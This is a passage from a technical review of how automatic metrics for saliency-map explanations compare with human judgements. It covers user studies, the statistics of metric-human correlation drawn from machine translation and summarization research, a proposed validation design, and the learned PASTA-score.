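Both metrics ranked the three methods in the same order as people's preferences, but participants named the object most often with Grad-CAM, which came last on everything else. Its lead over MorphoSHAP is small enough that it could be due to chance, but neither metric predicted that Grad-CAM would do so well. Its soft blobs may leave more of the object visible.

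### Estimating how often the network is right

The study by Kares and colleagues included Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME. Participants had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with saliency maps and estimated how often the network ResNet50 labels that class correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs the network would label correctly.

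The first two rows of the table measure ability and the next two record opinions. The last three are metrics:

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
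| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of importance inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Participants made the best estimates with Grad-CAM. The average error with Grad-CAM was 2.2 points smaller than with Guided Backpropagation (95% interval 0.2 to 4.2) and 3.2 points smaller than with LIME (1.3 to 5.1). For predictions about single photographs, only Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was significant. These advantages are small, and participants did poorly with all three methods, given that guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

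Grad-CAM may also have benefited from how its maps were displayed. The researchers laid its heatmap over a clearly visible photograph, whereas the photograph behind LIME's map was faint and Guided Backpropagation's map had none. All participants could see the original photograph above the map, but those in the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match the two in their heads.

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics: deletion, the share of importance inside the object's box, an entropy-based measure of complexity, and monotonicity, which measures whether the class score rises in line with the map's values as pixels are added.

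Guided Backpropagation probably should have been named best on a fifth metric, sparseness. Kares and colleagues took a low sparseness score to mean a concise map, so they named Grad-CAM the best. But sparseness is usually measured with the Gini index, which is higher for more concentrated maps. Guided Backpropagation had the highest sparseness and the lowest entropy, as one would expect if its maps were the most concentrated.

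The researchers then examined whether, within each method, participants made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. The table lists the significant results:

| Metric | Better score, better estimates | Better score, worse estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Guided Backpropagation, LIME | |
| Share of importance inside the box | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | |
| Complexity (entropy) | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
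| Sparseness, with low as better | | Guided Backpropagation, LIME |
| Insertion | | LIME |
| Monotonicity | | Guided Backpropagation |
| Stability | | Grad-CAM, LIME |

If the reading of sparseness is reversed, its two results move to the other column and are no longer surprising. The results for stability are still surprising, since participants made better estimates when small changes to the image altered the map more. Kares and colleagues suggest that sensitive maps may show people how the explanation responds to small changes. But participants never saw the altered images, so it is hard to see how they could have noticed this.

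The share of importance inside the box looks the most promising of these metrics. When it was 0.1 higher, participants' estimates were closer by about 1.4 points with Grad-CAM and 1.8 points with Guided Backpropagation. Deletion scores were also related to the accuracy of estimates in the expected direction for two methods, whereas Colin and colleagues found a weak or negative relation. The two results are compatible because the first compares maps from the same method and the second compares different methods, whose maps have different textures.

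Differences between classes could still explain all these associations. Some classes are easier for the network, which affects deletion and insertion scores, and these classes may also be easier for people to estimate. Each metric has only 12 values per method, one for each class. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

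### Why the orders of methods conflict

The table sets the four studies side by side:

| Study | Task | Does it require knowledge of the network? | Best saliency method for people | Metric results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Decide whether a label is right | Little, if the object is familiar | No clear winner on ImageNet | Localization: correlations from −0.12 to 0.22 |
| Colin and colleagues | Predict the network's label | Yes | Grad-CAM for huskies, plain gradient and SmoothGrad for leaves, none for foxes | Deletion: weak, possibly negative relation |
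| Biessmann and Refiano | Name the emotion in a masked face | No | Guided Backpropagation | No stable order |
| Kares and colleagues | Estimate accuracy and predict mistakes | Yes, though some photographs are obviously hard | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation best on four of seven |

Some of the results only seem to conflict, because the studies compared different methods. Guided Backpropagation came first in a study of three methods that did not include Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM came first for huskies in a study that did not include Guided Backpropagation. Only Kares and colleagues compared these two methods directly.

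How useful an explanation is depends on the task. Sharp edges help people recognise a face through a mask, but they don't help much in predicting when a network will fail. A blob can show that a network relies on snow, but not which detail of a leaf matters. The plain gradient came last for faces and tied for last for huskies, but tied for first for leaves.

A review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), supports this explanation. It separated tasks that focus on the AI, such as predicting its output, from tasks that focus on the image, such as classifying it with the AI's help. Saliency maps helped less often in image-focused tasks. The type of saliency method had surprisingly little influence on the results.

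Müller also found that the benefits depended on whether the AI was right. In AI-focused tasks, they usually appeared only when the AI's prediction was wrong, and in image-focused tasks, only when it was right. The share of wrong labels researchers include in a study can therefore change whether a method seems to help. That share was two thirds in the study by Nguyen and colleagues and half in the husky and fox tasks, far higher than for most classifiers in use.

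For these reasons, a metric that predicts how well people do in one task may not work in another. The share of importance inside the object's bounding box may be a reasonable guide when people estimate a normal network's accuracy, but it would be a poor one when they are looking for a network's hidden reliance on snow.

### Changing only the correctness

Real explanation methods differ in texture, sharpness and colour as well as in correctness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of correctness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing explanations whose correctness they could set exactly. They used curves instead of photographs so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the objects.

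Each curve was a random wiggle with a peak or a valley added at a random place. A simulated AI assigned curves with the added peak to class A and those with the added valley to class B. A heatmap highlighted part of the curve, and the researchers shifted it so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the feature that decided the class. The maps otherwise looked alike. The 200 participants each worked at one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, with the heatmap still visible:

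| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants would score 50% by guessing. They did significantly worse with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct maps. Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, apparently because most people were already close to guessing at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. A metric could therefore accurately rate one map as more correct than another even when neither is correct enough to help anyone.

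These results make it likely that faithfulness matters to people, despite the weak results for deletion. They also fit the distinction between "where" and "what", because even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, and participants had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered. With such heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance.

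Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor substitute for the test. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly close to zero at the other levels of correctness.

The exact percentages may not carry over to saliency maps. The AI was simulated and followed a single simple rule, and Baer and colleagues defined correctness as overlap with a known feature, which is not what deletion measures. With photographs, people can also use what they already know, which might compensate for a poor map or lead them to misread a correct one. Researchers could test whether the percentages hold by training a network to rely on a known cue, such as snow, and shifting the highlighted region by set amounts in the same way.

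## Why agreement with people is hard to establish

Studies have mostly found weak agreement between automatic metrics and human judgements, with a few stronger results. Neither weak nor strong agreement settles whether a metric can replace human judgements, because a useless metric can match people's ranking of methods by luck, and noisy ratings can make a good metric look poor. Researchers in machine translation and text summarization have checked metrics against human judgements for much longer than saliency map researchers have, and they have already run into most of these problems.

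### Too few methods

Three methods have six possible orders, so a metric that ranks them at random has a one-in-six chance of matching people's order. If researchers try seven such metrics on three methods, as many as Kares and colleagues used, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or 72%. The chance is lower in practice because real metrics tend to resemble each other.

The table shows how the problem shrinks as the number of methods grows. The test is two-sided, so it also counts equally strong agreement in the reverse direction:

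| Methods | Chance of a perfect match by luck | Smallest Spearman correlation significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | none |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | none |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | 0.648 |
| 20 | negligible | 0.447 |

Six methods can be ranked in 720 orders. Of these, 12 give a correlation of 0.886 or more and 12 give −0.886 or less, 3.3% in total. The next value down, 0.829, is not significant at the 5% level, because a correlation at least that strong in either direction occurs by chance 5.8% of the time.

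A significant result only makes a correlation of zero unlikely. An approximate 95% interval for the true Spearman correlation is

tanh( arctanh(r) ± 1.96 · √(1 + r²/2) / √(n − 3) )

where r is the observed correlation and n is the number of methods. If r is 0.8, the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.98 with six methods and from 0.50 to 0.93 with twenty.

Researchers still publish correlations based on only three systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports a perfect Spearman correlation between metric scores and human scores for Fongbe, a West African language. But the scores it lists give a correlation of only 0.5 for BLEU, a metric that counts short word sequences shared with a human translation. People scored Gemini 2.20, GPT-4o 1.05 and Claude 1.03, while BLEU ranked Claude above GPT-4o. The 0.02 difference between the human scores for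 GPT-4o and Claude may be due to chance, so the human ranking is uncertain too.

Apart from averages, every system-level Kendall correlation in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) is 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33, which are possible values when three systems are ranked. The paper takes the many perfect scores as confirming that the metrics are effective. But metrics that all count overlapping words tend to rank systems in the same order, so if one matches the human ranking by luck, the others probably will too.

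A saliency study with 1,000 photographs and six methods has only six points for a correlation between methods, and adding photographs does not make up for the lack of methods. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) found a similar problem in three collections of summaries, written by 16 to 58 systems. They calculated a 95% interval from half of the systems and documents, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The interval contained it in 58% to 70% of trials when they allowed only for chance in the choice of documents, and in 82% to 98% when they also allowed for chance in the choice of systems.

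Even with 16 systems, the estimate of agreement with people was very uncertain. For ROUGE-2, a standard metric that counts word pairs shared with a human summary, the interval for Kendall's τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84. This means the metric could be putting anywhere from less than a tenth to more than half of the pairs of systems in the wrong order.

One very bad system can also produce a high correlation almost by itself. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined the metric YiSi-2 on 22 English-to-German translation systems. Its Pearson correlation with human judgments was 0.92, but −0.01 without the two outlying systems. For English to Russian, the correlation was −0.77, but 0.13 without one bad system that YiSi-2 had scored highly. A saliency study that includes random noise among its methods could have the same problem, since a metric might get a high correlation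 just by scoring the noise low.

### Noisy ratings

Noise in the ratings usually makes agreement look weaker than it is. The reliability of a set of scores is the correlation one would expect between it and an independent repeat of the same measurement. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of metric)

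If the true correlation is 0.8, the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the metric has a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.54. Many automatic metrics, including max-sensitivity and faithfulness correlation, rely on random samples, so their reliability can be below 1.

Averaging over more raters helps. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

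kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, five raters give 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. The table shows what happens to a true correlation of 0.8 if the metric's reliability is 0.9:

| Raters per map | Reliability of the average rating | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Adding more maps only narrows the interval around the observed correlation. With one rater per map, the interval converges on 0.42, not 0.8.

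Researchers can try to undo the loss by dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the first formula. This correction works poorly when reliability is low because the reliabilities are themselves uncertain. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated psychological tests with realistic noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

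Correcting a correlation for measurement noise can give a rough idea of how much the noise could have weakened it. In the PASTA dataset, the correlation between faithfulness and people's ratings was at most 0.08. Even if the reliability were only 0.3 for the ratings and 0.5 for the metric, the corrected correlation would be about 0.2. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to be hiding a strong relation.

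### The human ceiling

A correlation of 0.5 with human rankings may be poor or excellent, depending on how well people agree with each other. Researchers therefore need to know the human ceiling, which is the agreement that a person or an ideal proxy would reach on the same maps.

The simplest way to calculate a ceiling is to correlate each rater's scores with the group average, but if that average includes the rater's own scores, this has the same flaw as PASTA's agreement figures. If five people rate maps at random, each person's scores still have a correlation of about 1/√5, or 0.45, with the average of all five. Leaving the rater out of the average brings the correlation down to zero.

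*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) estimates bounds on how well an ideal model could perform by correlating each person's data with the average of everyone's data and with the average of everyone else's. The method comes from brain research but also applies to ratings. Suppose the scores of any two of five raters have a correlation of 0.3. A rater's scores then have a correlation of 0.66 with the average of all five and 0.44 with the average of the other four. An ideal proxy, equal to the average of an unlimited number of raters, would have a correlation of √0.3, or 0.55, with a single rater. The 0.66 is too high because the average of all five includes the rater's own noise, and the 0.44 is too low because four raters give only a rough average.

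Researchers should compare a metric and a person against the same target. In this example, a typical rater has a correlation of 0.44 with the average of the other four, so a metric with 0.5 does better than a typical rater. If any two raters had a correlation of 0.9, a typical rater would reach 0.94, and a metric with 0.5 would do far worse.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this idea into a test of whether a language model can replace human raters. The test leaves out each rater in turn and checks, item by item, whether the model or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the raters, after a small allowance for being cheaper. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

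That test assumes that the same people rate every item, which is rare in large online studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and a few human ratings of each, replaces one rating per item with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the ratings changes. The model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than a set share, by default a tenth. About 100 items were often enough. Language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

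Researchers can't apply either test directly to a saliency metric, because its scores, such as a deletion score of 0.32, are not on the raters' scale of 1 to 5. They would first have to convert the scores into ratings, and they should work out the conversion on maps they don't use in the test.

### Good methods and good maps

A metric can be excellent at identifying good methods and useless for judging single maps. Suppose three methods each explain three photographs. People rate the maps from 1 to 5, and a metric scores them from 0 to 1, with higher scores better (the numbers are invented):

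| | Photograph 1: people / metric | Photograph 2: people / metric | Photograph 3: people / metric | Average: people / metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5 / 0.7 | 4 / 0.8 | 3 / 0.9 | 4 / 0.8 |
| Method B | 4 / 0.4 | 3 / 0.5 | 2 / 0.6 | 3 / 0.5 |
| Method C | 3 / 0.1 | 2 / 0.2 | 1 / 0.3 | 2 / 0.2 |

The correlation between the averages is 1, and the metric ranks the three methods in the same order as people do on each photograph. But within each method the correlation is −1, because the metric gives higher scores to the maps that people like less. Pooling all nine maps gives a correlation of 0.45, which describes none of these relations.

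On a scale from 0 to 1, A's three maps get 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50. With ε = 0.2, only the first is valid, yet the metric scores it lowest of the three. This could happen if the network is more confident about photograph 3, since higher confidence tends to raise the insertion score of any map. The metric would help a researcher choose a method, but it would not help a doctor who already uses method A and wants to know whether today's map is valid.

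Translation metrics show the same split in real data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) ranks metrics for Japanese-to-English translation by their correlation with human judgments. MetricX-23-c ranked 12th on comparisons between systems translating the same text, 22nd when all translations were pooled, and 25th on comparisons between texts translated by the same system.

A weaker correlation can also be statistically significant when a stronger one is not. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) compared metrics with human judgements of computer-generated texts. Across systems, most correlations were moderate, from 0.49 to 0.59, but not significant. Across single sentences, the correlations were lower, yet all of them were significant because there were many more sentences than systems. Reporting only the p-values would make the weaker correlations look like the better evidence.

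### Correlation and verdicts

Even the right kind of correlation doesn't show how often a metric gives the right verdict on validity. If validity means ranking above more than 90% of the other maps, the valid maps are people's top tenth. The table shows how many of the metric's top tenth would be among them, if both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution. It also shows how often the metric and people would prefer the same map in a random pair:

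| Correlation | Same preference in a random pair | Metric's top tenth that is also in people's top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 69% |

At a correlation of 0.5, higher than any metric achieved in PASTA, about two thirds of the maps in the metric's top tenth would not be valid. Even at 0.9, nearly a third would be invalid.

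A proxy's scores can correlate perfectly with people's scores and still lead to different verdicts. Suppose people score three maps 0.75, 0.78 and 0.85, and the proxy's score for each map is 0.1 higher. The correlation is 1, but at a threshold of 0.8, all three maps pass on the proxy's scores and only one passes on people's scores.

Conversely, a metric with a low correlation can separate valid maps from invalid ones perfectly. Suppose 10% of maps are valid, and a metric scores every valid map above every invalid one but orders the maps randomly within each group. If p is the share of valid maps, the expected Spearman correlation is 3p(1 − p), which is only 0.27 here. Someone who looked only at the correlation would probably reject this metric, even though a threshold between the two groups would classify every map correctly.

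Researchers can avoid both errors by reporting the share of accepted maps that people judge valid and the share of valid maps that the metric accepts. Overall accuracy is less informative because, if 10% of maps are valid, a metric that rejects everything is right 90% of the time.

Mathur and colleagues looked at decisions as well as correlations, using 1,362 comparisons between pairs of translation systems. People saw no significant difference in more than half of the cases where BLEU showed a significant difference of up to 3 points, and they preferred one system in about half of the cases where BLEU showed no significant difference. Combining metrics would not have solved the problem, because more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics tested.

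A metric that is too weak to replace human ratings can still reduce the number researchers need. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* uses prediction-powered evaluation, which combines metric scores for many items with human ratings for a few. In a simple version, people rate a random sample of maps, and researchers adjust the average rating for how the sample's metric scores differ from those of all the maps. If metric scores cost nothing, this saves a share of the ratings equal to about the square of the correlation between scores and ratings, or 25% for a correlation of 0.5. For a correlation of 0.08, it saves less than 1%. The saving applies to estimates of averages, such as how much people like Grad-CAM overall, not to ratings of individual maps.

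### New methods and tuned methods

A metric that agrees with people about existing explanation methods may disagree with them about a new one. Suppose a metric orders five methods exactly as people do, and a sixth is added that the metric ranks first and people rank last. Each of the original five is now one place lower in the metric's order than in people's, and the new method is five places higher. The squared rank differences add up to 5 + 25 = 30, and the Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.14.

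BLEU scores correlated poorly with human ratings in most years from 2006 to 2012, even though the metric hardly changed. Mathur and colleagues suggest that rule-based translation systems were responsible, since people rated them well but they did not score well on BLEU. Once most systems were neural networks, the correlation was usually high.

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes a similar problem with GPT-3, an early large language model. People in one study preferred GPT-3's summaries, but metrics based on human-written summaries tended to score them lower. The review also finds that conclusions about older metrics often did not carry over between datasets. For example, ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, was the weakest version of ROUGE in one study of news summaries but the best in another study on different data. Liedeker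 and colleagues found comparable differences between datasets for counterfactual explanations.

The reference that a metric relies on can also become outdated. Many translation metrics are based on the assumption that a human translation is better than the machine translations they score. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, checked this in an annual translation competition. Human translations came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. The researchers also put wrong names into the human translations and tested whether metrics could detect them. The best metric gave a higher score with the corrupted reference in 23% of cases, and an older metric based on matching characters did so in 98%. Localization metrics for saliency maps, which use outlines drawn by people as the reference, can go wrong in a similar way.

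Agreement with people is hardest to establish for methods that developers tune to a metric. If a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with people's ratings, a map that scores two standard deviations above average on the metric should, on average, be one standard deviation above average in people's ratings. That prediction assumes the map came from the same kinds of method as those used to measure the correlation. A developer who tunes a method to the metric may raise its score by changing the maps in ways that people don't care about, and the expected gain in ratings could then be zero.

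### A validation design

The best translation studies are much larger than most studies of explanations. The competition data in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) cover 12 to 26 systems and 557 to 1,976 text segments per language pair. Some also include two extra rounds of human annotation to measure how much annotators agree. A study of saliency maps could be smaller and still deal with most of the problems above. The sizes suggested here are reasonable starting points rather than strict requirements.

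The researchers would begin with 24 explanation methods and 100 randomly chosen photographs, which gives 2,400 maps. They should not pick maps that look especially good or bad. Deutsch and colleagues found higher correlations on a set of summaries that other researchers had chosen to cover a range of metric scores, probably because those summaries were easier to tell apart. Random noise, an edge detector and a blob in the centre would be useful controls, but the researchers should exclude them from the correlations so that they don't act as outliers.

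Twenty people would judge each map. They would see the photograph, the network's label and the map, always in the same display style, and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the map acceptably explains the label. That makes 48,000 answers, or 240 from each of 200 people, less than a tenth of the number in PASTA.

The researchers would randomly divide each map's raters into two panels of ten. At ε = 0.2, a map is valid for a panel if at least nine of its members accept it. The human ceiling is how well the second panel's verdicts match the first panel's. The panels will often disagree about maps near the threshold. If 85% of all people would accept a map, a panel of ten will find it valid only 54% of the time.

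Before looking at the results, the researchers would settle the details of the metric, including how it fills in missing pixels. They would then use 16 of the methods and 50 of the photographs to choose a cut-off for the metric's score. The other eight methods would be for testing only, and at least two of them should be tuned to the metric. The main test would apply these eight methods to the other 50 photographs, producing 400 maps, with the cut-off unchanged. Testing the first 16 methods on the new photographs as well would show whether any failure comes from the new methods or just from the new images.

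The metric would pass if its verdicts matched the first panel's nearly as well as the second panel's did, for example within five percentage points on both of the shares above. The researchers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling the test methods and photographs together. With only eight methods, the interval may well be wide, and if so, adding methods would help more than adding photographs. Having few valid maps would also widen the interval. If only 40 of the 400 are valid and the metric finds 80% of them, the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 92%, even before allowing for differences between methods. The researchers should also report results at several values of ε.

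The same data would give the other figures readers need, including the correlation between the averages of all 24 methods and the correlation within each method. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) offers an easy way to improve the first of these. Running the metric on all available inputs, not just those that people rated, gave more stable averages and narrower intervals. For saliency maps, this might mean scoring each method on thousands of additional photographs.

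To compare two metrics, the researchers could use a permutation test. They would put both metrics' scores on the same scale, swap the two scores for about half of the maps, chosen at random, and recalculate the difference between the metrics' correlations with people. They would repeat this thousands of times and count how often the difference is as large as the original one. In simulations by Deutsch and colleagues, this test detected real differences more often than the two alternatives they tried.

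The researchers would then repeat the test on a second network without changing the cut-off, because the methods people preferred in PASTA differed between networks. They would also need to repeat it as new explanation methods appear, just as translation researchers have tested their metrics on newly submitted systems nearly every year since 2007.

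## Models that predict people's judgements

Deletion, sparseness and the other standard metrics are each based on a researcher's idea of what makes an explanation good. Researchers can instead collect people's judgements and train a model to predict them. This has worked for image similarity, the problem to which Huang and colleagues compared the human ranking. One example is LPIPS (2018), the measure Colin and colleagues used to compare highlighted regions. Its developers showed people a piece of an image with two distorted copies and asked which copy looked more like the original. They then ran such images through a trained network and weighted the differences between its internal activations so that the resulting distance matched people's choices.

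This approach is harder to apply to explanations than to image similarity. When people judge similarity, the images contain everything they need, and the metric should reproduce their perception. A rater judging a saliency map can't see what the network relied on, so a model could predict the ratings perfectly and still fail to detect false maps. "Which copy looks more similar?" is also a clearer question, which raters answer mostly by instinct, than "Can you trust this explanation?" A new explanation method can also produce maps unlike any that people have rated.

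### How the PASTA-score works

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the ratings in PASTA to train the PASTA-score, which predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that people would give an explanation. For a heatmap of the husky photograph, it works like this:

1. A program lays the heatmap over the photograph, much as the raters saw it.
2. An image encoder turns the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture shows. The encoder comes from a vision-language model such as CLIP or SigLIP, which other researchers trained to match images with text.
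3. The program adds the network's label to the embedding, as a list of zeros with a one in the position for "husky".
4. A small scoring network, with hidden layers of 512 and 64 units, converts all these numbers into a rating.

For an explanation made of named concepts, the program writes out the 15 most important ones and uses the model's text encoder instead. Vision-language models represent images and text in the same way, so one scoring network can rate both kinds of explanation.

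The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training. PASTA has only about 21,100 explanations, far too few to train a network to interpret images, so the encoder supplies general knowledge about images and only the scoring network learns from the ratings. Training takes about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

The scoring network learns by reducing a loss with three parts:

L = L_cos + 0.001 · L_mse + 0.01 · L_rank

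L_cos is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual ratings, so it is low when the two sets of ratings are in similar proportions. Doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. L_mse is the mean squared error, which ties the predictions to the scale from 1 to 5. L_rank penalizes pairs of explanations in the wrong order. If people's ratings are m₁ and m₂ and the predictions are p₁ and p₂, the penalty is

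max(0, −(p₁ − p₂)(m₁ − m₂))

Suppose people gave two maps scores of 4 and 2. Predictions of 2.5 and 3 have the wrong order, so the penalty is −(−0.5)(2) = 1. Predictions of 3.5 and 2 have the right order, so the penalty is 0.

The target is the most common of the five ratings for each explanation. Using the mean instead raised the correlation between predictions and targets from 0.50 to 0.53 on the question of whether an explanation matches the rater's own. The mean is probably less noisy, but the researchers kept the most common rating as their standard.

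### How well the score matches the raters

A fair test of the scoring network needs explanations it wasn't trained on. In each of five runs, the researchers randomly chose 70% of the images and 70% of the 46 combinations of method and network, and trained only on explanations that belonged to both selections. They built the validation and test sets from explanations that belonged to neither and discarded the rest. Training therefore used about half of the explanations (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), and validation and testing together used at most 9%.

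The paper states that no explanation method appears in more than one of these sets, but the split separates the 46 combinations, not the 20 methods. Grad-CAM on one network can be in the training set while Grad-CAM on another network is in the test set. The test therefore shows how well the score works on new images and new combinations, but not on an entirely new method. It also involves no new raters.

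The table shows Spearman correlations for the SigLIP version of the score. The "single rater" column is the agreement between one rater and the most common rating. The last column repeats the results for max-sensitivity, the best of the standard metrics in PASTA, without their signs:

| What raters judged | PASTA-score | Single rater | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether it matches their own explanation | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
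| 2. Whether they can trust it | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 3. Whether it is easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 4. Whether anyone could understand it | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 5. How much it changes after a light alteration | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 6. How much it changes after a strong alteration | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

On the first two questions, the PASTA-score is clearly better than any standard metric. With a correlation of 0.50, it would be higher for the map that people prefer in about two out of three random pairs. On the other four questions, it is only slightly better than max-sensitivity, and no other encoder got above 0.25. The comparison is rough because the figures for max-sensitivity cover only saliency maps, while the PASTA-score was also tested on concept explanations.

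The score may be almost unable to predict answers to Questions 5 and 6, where raters compared the explanation of the original image with that of an altered one. In the procedure the paper describes, the encoder receives only one overlay, so the score would have to estimate how much the explanation changed from that one alone.

The gap between the score and a single rater is smaller than it looks, because the most common rating includes the rater's own vote. On question 1, the score is still typically off by about one point on a five-point scale.

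Two further experiments suggest that the score depends mostly on how the overlay looks. Leaving out the network's label lowered the correlation on question 1 only from 0.501 to 0.497, perhaps because the photograph usually reveals the label. Replacing the scoring network with a support vector machine left the correlation at 0.501. The researchers report correlations only across all test explanations together, so part of the correlation may come from recognising the kinds of map that raters generally liked. It is unclear how well the score distinguishes good Grad-CAM maps from bad ones.

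### An outside check on three methods

The researchers also compared the PASTA-score with an earlier benchmark built around the Human Saliency Imitator, a model that draws maps meant to resemble those people would draw. The benchmark measures how far each method's maps are from the imitator's:

| Method | Distance from the imitator's maps (lower is better) | PASTA-score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
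| RISE | 0.442 | 3.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 3.150 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.890 | 1.846 |

Kazmierczak and colleagues write that the rankings "remain consistent", but RISE and Grad-CAM swap places between the benchmark and the PASTA-score. The rank correlation is 0.5, and a random order of three methods would reach at least that value half the time. The difference between PASTA-scores of 3.113 and 3.150 is so small that the two methods may effectively be tied, but they are far apart in the benchmark.

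The check gives the score some support, since both measures rank Guided Backpropagation last by a wide margin and PASTA contains no maps from that method. But the benchmark compares maps with a model's output rather than with people's ratings, so the agreement is between two proxies.

### Tuning maps to predicted approval

A cheap score makes it tempting to change maps until they score well. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this with RISE, which hides random parts of a photograph many times and runs the network on what remains. It gives each mask a weight equal to the resulting class score and combines the masks into a map. The researchers replaced the weight with

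w = λ · S_PASTA + (1 − λ) · S_class

S_class is the network's class score, S_PASTA is the predicted rating, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE.

With some weight on the PASTA-score, the example maps were slightly more precise, with fewer vague areas. At λ = 1, which uses the PASTA-score alone, the maps highlighted invented regions and left out others. The researchers also noticed that the score favours large heatmaps. These observations come from a few example images, and the new maps were not rated by people.

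The failure at λ = 1 occurs because the formula no longer uses the network's class score, only the PASTA-score, which depends on the photograph, the map and the label. Two networks that label the same photograph "husky", one because of the dog and the other because of the snow, therefore get the same map.

Tuning can go wrong even if the formula still depends partly on the network. Errors in the predictor, such as overrating large heatmaps, may raise a tuned map's predicted rating without improving people's real opinion of it. New ratings from people would reveal this, but they wouldn't reveal false maps that match people's expectations, which even a perfect predictor would rate highly. To find those, developers would have to check the tuned maps on a network known to rely on a particular cue, such as snow.

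Choosing between existing maps is a milder form of tuning. For each image, the researchers picked the ResNet50 map with the highest PASTA-score. Nearly half of the chosen maps came from FullGrad. Average faithfulness correlation was 0.063 for the chosen maps and 0.058 for all the methods together. The researchers conclude that PASTA can make explanations easier to interpret without making them less faithful. The averages are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence that the selection preserves faithfulness, because both are close to zero and the metric is unreliable for photographs. An average could also hide the cases that matter most, in which the network relies on something unexpected and the selection discards the map that shows it.

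The score seems safer for finding maps that deserve a closer look. When the researchers explained CLIP classifiers of increasing size, predicted ratings fell for methods that use the network's internal activations, but not for methods that alter the image. The low scores led the researchers to a fault they could see for themselves in the example maps, which had spurious bright spots in the background that larger transformers are known to produce.

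### Language models in place of participants

Researchers can also ask a general-purpose model that hasn't been trained on ratings to act as a study participant. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested this in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* with multimodal language models, which accept text and images.

They don't assume that one explanation is best for everything. Instead, they define a separate ranking for each purpose p:

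M_p(e) = average of φ after people have used explanation e

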